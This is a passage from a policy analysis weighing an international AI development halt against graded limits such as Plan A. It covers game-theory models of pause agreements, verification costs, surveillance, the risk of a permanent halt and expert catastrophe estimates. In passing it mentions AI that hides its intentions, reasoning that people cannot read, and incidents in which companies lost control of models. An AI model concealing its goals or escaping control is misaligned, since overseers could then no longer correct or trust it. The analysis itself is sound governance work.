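In Gan's model, a takeoff that would normally last 18 months lasts about 11 months after a one-year pause and six and a half after a two-year pause. Forethought expects computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A, and with that growth Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about three months. A shorter takeoff would leave regulators, and anyone trying to restore the deal, less time to act.

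*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that if an agreement collapsed with AI chips still in place, the world could easily be worse off than if it had never slowed down. Plan A still favors building the chips because spare computing power lets developers choose safer designs that are less efficient. For example, countries could ban models that reason in a form people cannot read, and use more computing power to reach the same ability without them.

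Plan A's remedy is to put each country's new data centers where its rival could easily attack them. American computing power goes to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese computing power goes to Canada. If the deal breaks down, each country destroys its own machines before the other can seize them, and both fall back on smaller stocks of chips agreed on in advance.

The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that leaders would accept a deal like the one in the scenario, which would let either country easily cripple the other's economy, though it would then suffer the same in return. Leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. The objection is serious because the overhang remains without some such arrangement.

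A full halt also creates an overhang if chip factories keep running. MIRI's draft agreement would require a withdrawing country to help disable its large clusters during its 12-month notice period. A country leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply, so the rule would need to be backed by force.

### How long two rivals could keep an agreement

The growth of computing power can undermine an agreement long before anyone leaves it. Gan models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research, so the gap between their best models stays the same. But the follower's available computing power grows each month, so the later it starts developing in secret, the less time it needs to overtake the leader. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

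To find out when the clock runs out, Gan gives each country a value for every outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause (worth about 2.5 to each) to a race (1.0), but each would do even better by cheating successfully (3.2). A cheater who is caught in time ends up in a race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. At that point, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as a joint pause.

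Inspectors have only as long as the follower would take to catch up. As that time shrinks, they have to look harder to keep the same 32% chance, which costs more. The last column of the next table uses the same units as the values above.

| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
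| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than 1.5, and a race becomes worth more to each country than a monitored pause, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

The date itself means little because Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. How the date changes under different assumptions matters more. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart development after discovering a breach, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. If both sides promised to do equally good safety research, with inspections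 to confirm it, the limit would rise to 25.5 months because the pause itself would be more valuable.

An agreement between two equally advanced countries lasts less time than one between a clear leader and a follower. If a cheater needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement between equals lasts 12.4 months. If a lead worth six months is enough, no agreement is possible. A deal therefore becomes harder to sustain as China closes the gap, which is an argument for negotiating early.

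A longer agreement would be well worth having. Gan estimates these chances of catastrophe when both countries comply and then resume development:

| Length of the joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause, both race | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

A one-year joint pause is hardly better than the leader pausing alone, which leaves a 29% risk. The agreement is valuable because it can continue after the first year, when a leader acting alone would have to resume development or lose its lead. But these figures again depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the top-expert level ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%, because an agreement that ends in a race only postpones much of the problem.

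Deterrence also offers limited protection. At the point where cheating just stops being attractive, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence may be enough between two governments that weigh the odds, but not if one of them is reckless or thinks it has found a way to hide its cheating.

Another flaw is that the leader's threat to resume the race, which is meant to deter cheating, may not be believable. In the game, governments think a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they believed the 80% in Gan's own simulation, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement would last only from then until month 10.4. Governments that fully accepted the pessimists' view would need some other penalty for cheating, such as MIRI's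 sanctions and military strikes.

Plan A's five-year pause and a halt of several decades would both run far past 18.9 months, so both depend on changing the conditions that set that limit. A halt that begins early could last longer, because a cheater would have further to go. If a secret project needed three years of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, Gan's formula for equal rivals would let the agreement last almost four years, which is still far short of decades. The limit would disappear only if computing power stopped growing, so a very long halt would need to restrict the supply of chips as well as their use. Plan A would then lose the spare computing power that its safer designs are supposed to run on.

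## Enforcement costs and the risk of a permanent halt

The calculations so far have mostly left out C, the cost of enforcing a policy. Some of that cost is money for equipment and inspectors. The rest is harder to measure because it consists of lost freedom, opportunities for abuse and a greater danger of war. A halt could also stay in place permanently after it was no longer needed, and the loss from delay would then never end.

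### What inspectors have to watch

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | US risk ceiling | License to release a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and existing stocks worldwide | The same | US companies' stocks | Little |
| Data centers | Every cluster above 16 H100s | Nearly all large sites | US companies' sites | Little |
| Training runs | Size and methods | Size, code and methods | Size, methods and danger | Which models need testing |
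| AI used in research | Increasingly | Yes | Yes, closely | Only if the license covers internal use |
| New algorithms | Nobody may develop or publish banned ones | Companies must publish theirs | Assessors must see them | No |

A halt and Plan A need much the same inspection of hardware, since neither the United States nor China would trust the other's count of its own chips. A halt adds a ban on research, which must also be enforced. MIRI's version, by Scher and colleagues, also covers very small clusters, with a limit of 16 H100s. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

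Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Training a model takes far more communication between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables between groups of chips could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes these methods as early-stage research, and better techniques for training across distant sites might make training possible even with slow cables.

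A risk ceiling needs fewer inspectors around the world than a halt, but much closer inspection of each company. Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly have to find out whether anyone is training a large model, while assessors enforcing a ceiling have to judge how dangerous each model is by reading the company's code, questioning its staff and studying how it uses AI internally. Auditing minimum compute shares raises a similar problem.

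The halt becomes less simple to enforce as AI improves. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They thought the second check could wait, because the models of the time did not obviously do much to advance AI research. Anthropic's models now improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so enforcing a halt that left such models in use would also require checking what researchers were using them for.

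### The price of verification

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare. It also expects the first verification equipment to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, so the added cost would be roughly $1 billion to $8 billion a year. That is less than 0.01% of the world's output, so it should affect almost no one's choice between a halt and graded limits.

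The technology does not fully exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* says it would take one or two years to get ready, and that the United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that can report on their own use and resist tampering by a government. Until those chips are ready, they would rely on inspectors inside the data centers.

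The estimates also cover only verification equipment. They leave out inspectors' salaries, the intelligence work needed to find the remaining 1% of computing power, any compensation for owners, and the cost of idle chips. MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If a tenth of one year's new equipment stood idle as a result, the waste would be about $84 billion, ten times the highest yearly estimate for verification equipment.

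Someone also has to decide how to act on the information from monitoring. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor computing power but includes no procedures for making decisions. A halt requires fewer such decisions while it lasts, so it is easier to administer in this respect.

Some of the monitoring may happen whichever policy is adopted. IFP, a think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, recommends that the government track chip sales and prepare verification measures with China. The extra cost of a halt or of Plan A would then be only what each adds to this monitoring.

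### Chip rules and surveillance

Several critics of Plan A said that its chip rules would create an Orwellian surveillance state. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the chip rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that buy them have to register and submit to inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the regulation.

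Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year anyway. Alexander adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and hardly anyone objected.

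Alexander concedes that Plan A would bring some real losses of freedom. It would ban training new open-weight models after 2030. It might also have to limit ordinary computers, since linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers could be enough to train one leading model. If production of these devices were on course to double, governments would cap it or require chips that cannot train AI. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models without the rule that companies publish their algorithms, which is meant to spread power more widely.

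The comparison with Xanax works well for hardware but less well for a full halt, because doctors can still prescribe Xanax, while a halt would forbid anyone to make the product that companies most want to make. Alexander contrasts the regulation of medicines with the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids and drug cartels. A halt would not create a black market on that scale, because few criminals can build a large data center. But if better algorithms made powerful AI cheap to train, the cocaine comparison would fit better.

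### Limits on research and speech

MIRI proposes to stop AI algorithms from improving, which it considers necessary if ordinary computers are to be left alone. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors who started by monitoring clusters of 16 H100s would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers. Restricting what a few thousand specialists may work on could therefore spare everyone else much more intrusive monitoring.

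Inspectors would interview these specialists, track their jobs and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A small group with ordinary computers and a new idea would be very hard to find.

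The ban might also be unconstitutional in the United States, where it is still unclear whether the government may ban ideas in this way. Scher's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A later case about publishing encryption software also ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

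Censorship would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks of AI. This is one reason a Plan A author at the AI Futures Project was wary of forbidding researchers to share ideas, though open to stricter limits if someone found a way to reduce the harm. Governments would not need to forbid anyone to publish under licensing or a risk ceiling.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, argues that any research ban is unlikely to last without a police state. The cost of computing has roughly halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban raised hardware costs elevenfold, about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase, and better algorithms would shorten that time. The essay tentatively concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require worldwide policing, and that the resulting distrust and corruption might outlast the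 pause.

The essay and MIRI both predict that surveillance will become extreme if hardware and algorithms keep improving. MIRI thinks governments can prevent those improvements by watching a small profession and a few chip factories, while the essay predicts that surveillance will spread to everyone. A five-year halt would give little evidence for either view, because the pressure to expand surveillance builds over time.

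### Abuse, leaks and the use of force

Besides the economic and strategic losses, Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and might expose sensitive information to inspectors. They still think racing to superintelligence is worse on balance.

They argue that whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could have unrivaled power, and that a government with a list of AI researchers is a modest danger by comparison. This is a good argument against full speed but a weaker one against graded limits, because Plan A is also meant to prevent a monopoly. Plan A predicts that by 2035 it would leave about ten companies in three to six countries with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. A halt avoids the danger of obedient superintelligence more reliably while it lasts, but it gives governments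 more control over who may do research.

The danger of leaks comes mostly from foreign inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data, though they could not take copies away. A country could also face up to 20 surprise inspections a year and would have 24 hours to open each site. Military data centers would face looser rules, which would protect secrets but also give governments an obvious place to cheat. Under Plan A, there would be fewer secrets to leak because companies publish their research. A ceiling that applied only in the United States would not need foreign inspectors.

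War is the most serious of these harms. A country that used the military option in MIRI's draft would have to explain publicly what it was trying to stop and when it would end its attack. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression, but a nuclear-armed country whose data centers had just been bombed might not keep that promise.

Governments sometimes use force against a dangerous technology, as they have against Iran's nuclear program. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many Iranian centrifuges with a computer virus in 2010. Fifteen years later both countries bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, so the earlier attack had at most delayed the program. Sanctions have worked no better against North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

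Scher sees one reason for optimism: a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too, so a government that understood this would not want to build one. But the coalition would mainly need to use force against governments that did not believe this.

Suppose that a war would destroy half the value of the future. In the second case of the invented example, the halt was worth 0.792 and graded limits 0.745, so enforcing the halt would have to add about a 12% chance of war to cancel its advantage. If the two policies were closer in value, a smaller chance would be enough. Only the difference in risk between the policies counts, though, and Plan A also relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's data centers.

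### Whether a halt would ever end

Some supporters of a halt don't want it to end. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, calls for a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. MIRI does want a halt to end, but under its draft agreement the United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the halt in place. A country that withdrew still could not resume development, because it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters.

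*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares earlier restrictions on technology:

| Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Combining DNA from different organisms, 1974 | Scientists soon lifted their voluntary pause |
| Making pathogens more dangerous for research, 2014 | The US government later lifted its pause |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | A 1963 treaty banned tests above ground with no end date |
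| Cloning humans and editing inheritable genes | Bans continue in many countries |
| Nuclear power in Germany, 2011 | A three-month pause became part of a permanent phase-out |

The DNA pause ended after scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on safety guidelines, which still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The 2014 pause stopped only government funding, as Scher points out, so it is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. An opponent of a long pause chose these few cases, so they cannot reliably estimate how often moratoria become permanent, but they do show that a pause can last longer than intended.

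Graded regulation can also turn into a lasting halt. Nuclear power plants are legal to build in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. An AI licensing authority might have the same effect, especially if it demanded proof of safety. According to the essay, it will probably be impossible, perhaps for decades, to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. The essay also argues that governments will become more afraid to end a pause the longer it lasts, because the compute overhang will keep growing.

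In 2023 the essay estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would impose laws with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Because this estimate is for such laws being imposed at all, it cannot be used as the chance that a halt, once adopted, becomes permanent.

Commercial pressure, however, would make a halt less likely to become permanent. Few companies lost much when governments banned human cloning, but AI companies and their investors would lose more from a halt and would lobby hard to lift it. Treaties with no end date also often fail. In 2002 the United States left one that limited missile defenses, and in 2019 it left another that banned certain nuclear missiles.

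The AI Futures Project's estimates for a deal to slow AI also suggest that such a deal is unlikely to be permanent. Friedman reports a chance of about 48% that the deal fails or loses most of its force within ten years. If a deal that survives the first decade then has a one-in-six chance of failing in every five years, in line with the group's figures for years five to ten, a new deal would have about a 12% chance of lasting 50 years and a 2% chance of lasting a century. Someone who expects a halt to collapse quickly cannot also think it very likely to last forever.

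### How permanence changes the calculation

Let z be the chance that a halt becomes permanent, and let R be the value of a world that never gets advanced AI, as a share of V. Then

Value of a halt = (1 − z) × (value if it ends as planned) + z × R × V

In the first case of the invented example, the halt already has a lower expected value than graded limits. In the second, its expected value is higher by 0.047, and the chance of permanence that would cancel this lead depends on R. In earlier sections, R is about 3% with Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, and takes much higher values in Jones's model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10%.

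| Basis for R | R | Chance of permanence that cancels the halt's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's life expectancies | 3% | 6% |
| Jones, γ close to 1 | 65% | 33% |
| Jones, γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate | 71% | 58% |
| Jones, γ = 2, with no effect on health | 95% | None |

The table keeps the example's other numbers fixed, although each model would also change the harm from an ordinary delay. The results still vary widely. A permanent halt would be a disappointment if AI's main benefit is more wealth for people who are already fairly rich, but if AI could let people live for centuries, even a 6% chance that the halt becomes permanent would reverse the example's conclusion.

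The risk that a halt becomes permanent is an even bigger problem for people who value the long-run future most. A 50-year delay matters little to them because trillions of future lives are at stake. But if those lives depend on advanced AI, perhaps because people could not settle other planets without it, never building it would lose nearly as much as extinction. Each percentage point of probability that the halt is permanent then cancels about one percentage point of reduced extinction risk. Supporters of a halt who discount the delay because the far future matters more must therefore also count the chance that the delay never ends.

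Graded limits may also carry a risk of becoming a permanent ban. If that risk were 5%, then on Bostrom's figures a halt would lose its advantage once its own chance of becoming permanent reached about 11%, up from 6%. The comparison depends on how much more likely a halt is than graded limits to become permanent, and nobody seems to have estimated that difference.

### Writing an exit into the agreement

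Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for ways to reduce this risk. He surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defenses, climate change and the ozone layer. None includes conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and would end. Their exit terms are mostly rules for how a country can leave if it changes its mind.

Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if countries keep enough control over their own policy to be willing to join.

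| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the agreement | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

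Ending the halt once preparedness has improved enough fits its purpose best, but experts disagree on how much improvement would be enough. A fixed end date is clear, but companies could spend the last years of the halt preparing to race. A period without incidents gives little evidence about stronger models that nobody has built, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

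Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If countries could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

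The important difference from MIRI's draft is that if countries disagree, MIRI's halt continues, while Finke's can end with alignment still unsolved. In the second case of the example, a return to full speed is worth about 0.20, ignoring anything researchers learned during the halt. A permanent halt is worth 0.03 on Bostrom's figures and at least 0.65 on Jones's. Finke's agreement, which might end too soon, is therefore better on Bostrom's figures, while MIRI's, which might never end, is better on Jones's.

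## How the answer depends on the probability of catastrophe

In the invented example, a halt had the higher expected value once the full-speed risk passed about 50%. An expert's probability of catastrophe is not enough to choose the right policy, because published estimates run from less than 0.01% to 99.9% and most of them measure something other than the full-speed risk.

### What the surveys asked

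*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, from October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked everyone how good or bad the long-run result would be, assuming that AI would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked each person one of three differently worded questions about extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the average answer to the version with a 100-year limit.

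The table also includes three other groups. A 2022 tournament included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave estimates before a private summit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience at a Harvard event.

| Group | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
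|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | An "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, if AI surpasses people at every task | None | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | Mean 14% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
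| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| People working on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if development is "unimpeded" | None | Mean 50.5% |

The two highest figures come from people who had chosen to work on the danger or to attend an event about it. The two lowest count only extinction, so they exclude a future in which people survive under the control of AI. Superforecasters still think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert saw a 62% chance.

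Small changes in wording can change experts' estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment by any route, 47% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. When they asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, 51% did, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain a gap that small. The researchers also gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but of being able to do every job only by 2116, a gap too large to be explained by chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a serious limitation of expert surveys.

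Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction encourages people to take the idea seriously. They may be right, but the general question, which mentioned extinction only as an example of a very bad result, produced the same median of 5%. A bigger problem is that these answers predate three years of rapid progress, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 describes the results of a 2024 survey as still to come.

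Estimates from famous people are harder to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, 20% for the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and less than 0.01% for another pioneer, Yann LeCun. It gives 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. It also lists Karnofsky at 50%, although he gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023.

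Estimates can also lose their original time limits when people repeat them. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as a 10% chance by 2030.

### The policy hidden in the number

Someone who quotes a single probability without naming a policy is averaging over the policies they expect:

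Overall probability = sum of (chance of each policy × risk under that policy)

In the second case of the invented example, the risk was 80% at full speed and 12% under a halt. Suppose someone accepts those figures and is 90% sure that governments will order a halt. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 19%. A reader who mistook this for the risk at full speed would conclude that a halt was unnecessary, but the figure is low only because the person expects a halt.

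A time limit can mislead in the other direction, because a ten-year halt would remove nearly all of the risk "within the next decade" even if the whole danger returned in year 11. For the general question in the 2023 survey, respondents had to assume that somebody builds the AI, so even a permanent ban could not lower their estimates.

A usable estimate would give separate figures for the risk under graded limits and the risk under a halt. Both figures would refer to the same outcome and cover a period long enough to include what happens after the halt ends.

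### Changing one assumption at a time

Let p be the full-speed risk. Graded limits leave a share g of it, and a halt leaves a share h. In the example, g is 30% and h is 15%. If enforcement is free, the halt has the higher expected value when

(1 − hp)(1 − δH) > (1 − gp)(1 − δG)

Solving for p gives

p > (δH − δG) / [g(1 − δG) − h(1 − δH)]

With the original losses from delay (2% for graded limits and 10% for a halt), the right side is 0.08 / (0.30 × 0.98 − 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.159, or about 50%. If the denominator is zero or negative, the halt never has the higher expected value.

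| Change to the example | g | h | δG | δH | A halt is best above a full-speed risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Delay loses almost nothing | 30% | 15% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| The halt has an even chance of collapse | 30% | 57.5% | 2% | 10% | Never |
| Both policies have an even chance of collapse | 65% | 57.5% | 2% | 10% | 67% |
| Graded limits barely work | 90% | 15% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
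| Graded limits work somewhat better | 20% | 15% | 2% | 10% | Never |

When delay loses almost nothing, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 0.001 / (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.999), or about 0.7%. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future could therefore support a halt even if they think catastrophe is less likely than most AI researchers report.

In the third row, 15% is the share of the full-speed risk that remains if a halt lasts. If the halt has a 50% chance of collapsing and returning the risk to its full-speed level, the expected share is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 100%, or 57.5%. That is more than remains under graded limits, so the halt has the lower expected value at every value of p. A halt is the safer policy only if its chance of collapse is below about 18%, and Lifland puts the chance that an international deal fails within five years at 35–40%. But graded limits that depend on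 a deal can fail too. If both policies have a 50% chance of collapse, a halt has the higher expected value when p is above 67%.

If graded limits leave 90% of the full-speed risk, a halt beats them once the probability of catastrophe at full speed exceeds about 11%. Full speed is still slightly better than both at that point, and a halt becomes the best of the three at about 12%. If graded limits leave less than about 22% of the risk, a halt cannot beat them in this example, even if catastrophe is certain at full speed. If they leave 20%, for instance, the formula gives a threshold of 131%.

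Two people could both expect an 18% risk under graded limits but disagree about the risk at full speed. One puts the full-speed risk at 90% and thinks graded limits would remove four-fifths of it. The other puts it at 20% and thinks they would remove a tenth. Both expect a halt to leave 15% of the full-speed risk. With the original losses from delay, graded limits are worth 0.80 to each of them, while a halt is worth 0.78 to the more worried person and 0.87 to the less worried one. The less worried person should therefore support the halt, because by their estimates it removes 15 more percentage points of risk than graded limits do, compared with only 4.5 by the other person's. The choice depends on this gap, so a high full-speed risk favors a halt only to the extent that it widens the gap.

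In Gan's model of two rival countries, a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87% if the countries race, and from 7% to 26% if they jointly pause for two years. Two people who assume these different takeoff lengths could therefore roughly agree about the danger of a race but disagree by a factor of nearly four about the danger that remains after the same pause.

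### Why pessimistic beliefs come together

People who assign a higher p usually assign a higher g too. Those who think catastrophe is nearly certain usually think so because they believe alignment research has made little progress on the hard part and expect a dangerous AI to hide its goals. For the same reasons, they expect safety research under graded limits to achieve little and threshold tests to miss the danger.

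If someone raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe under full-speed development from 20% to 95% and changes nothing else, a halt goes from having a lower expected value than graded limits to having a higher one, by 0.07. If they also decide that graded limits would leave 90% of that risk in place, the halt's lead grows to 0.63. So most of a pessimist's case for a halt comes from doubting that graded limits would reduce the risk much.

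The same pessimism can weaken the case for a halt. If safety research is unproductive, a halt that eventually ends may also leave 90% of the risk, which would make the halt worth 0.13 and graded limits worth 0.14. To be consistent, a pessimist who favors a halt must either have a reason to think the extra decades would help, such as a fundamentally different approach to alignment, or favor a halt that never ends.

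These links also matter to someone who is unsure how hard alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 10%, and graded limits leave a fifth of that, or 2%. If it is hard, the full-speed risk is 90%, and graded limits leave nine-tenths of that, or 81%. The overall risk under graded limits is the average of 2% and 81%, or 41.5%. Multiplying the average full-speed risk (50%) by the average share left (55%) gives only 27.5%, which is too low because graded limits tend to fail when the danger is greatest.

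Optimists tend to believe both that the risk is low and that ordinary safety work is effective. If the risk of catastrophe from full-speed development is 5% and safety work removes nearly all of it, a halt could reduce the risk only slightly further. This may be why optimists and pessimists find each other's positions baffling.

### Whether a high probability predicts support for a halt

Several people with high estimates of the risk prefer graded limits. On Greenblatt's estimates, strong international cooperation would leave only about 9% of the risk, far below the 22% at which a halt can start to have the higher expected value in the example. Lifland's estimates, 75% in a race and 28% under Plan A, would favor a halt that was sure to last. But if the 28% already allows for Plan A's own failures, a chance of about 16% that the halt collapses is enough to reverse the result. Lifland rejects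 Plan S mainly for fear that it would collapse.

The same estimate can also appear on both sides of the debate. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt by citing Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10–25% chance of causing a civilization-wide disaster, but Amodei himself wants licensing and speed limits.

In the broader 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Yet only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 39% chose faster progress. Unless quite different people answered the two questions, about two-fifths of those who saw at least a 5% chance did not choose slower progress. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they could not have been worrying about displacement.

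Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines the two options, so it doesn't show how many researchers favored graded limits and how many favored a halt.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked national security practitioners to compare the chance of an AI catastrophe with the threshold they would set for pushing on to keep the American lead. This is more useful than asking only for a probability, since two people who both say 10% may have very different thresholds. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the chance was at or above their threshold. The survey closed before the incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

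Some disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. This does not show that their estimates are too low, since the people who study those ideas most may have been worried to begin with. None of these surveys seems to have recorded both each person's probabilities and their choice between a halt and graded limits, so the evidence on how one affects the other is indirect.

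### Future generations and people alive now

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) conservatively estimates that every second of delay in spreading civilization through the nearby galaxies loses the potential for a hundred trillion lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of those potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

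If a good future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses a millionth of a percent of its value. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

If we count only deaths among people alive now, a halt that lasts ten years longer than graded limits has to lower the risk of catastrophe by nearly eight percentage points more than the limits do to be the better choice. That is about eight million times the reduction required on the long-run view.

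If a halt makes catastrophe ten percentage points less likely than graded limits do, both views favor the halt, and if it is no safer, neither does. The views can disagree only when the difference in risk is between zero and ten points. In an online debate about pausing AI, one opponent of a pause said that a five-year delay would not be worth a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, but that a reduction of ten points would make the case for it much stronger. Another participant replied that a five-year delay would achieve about ten points, so their remaining disagreement was more about AI than about ethics.

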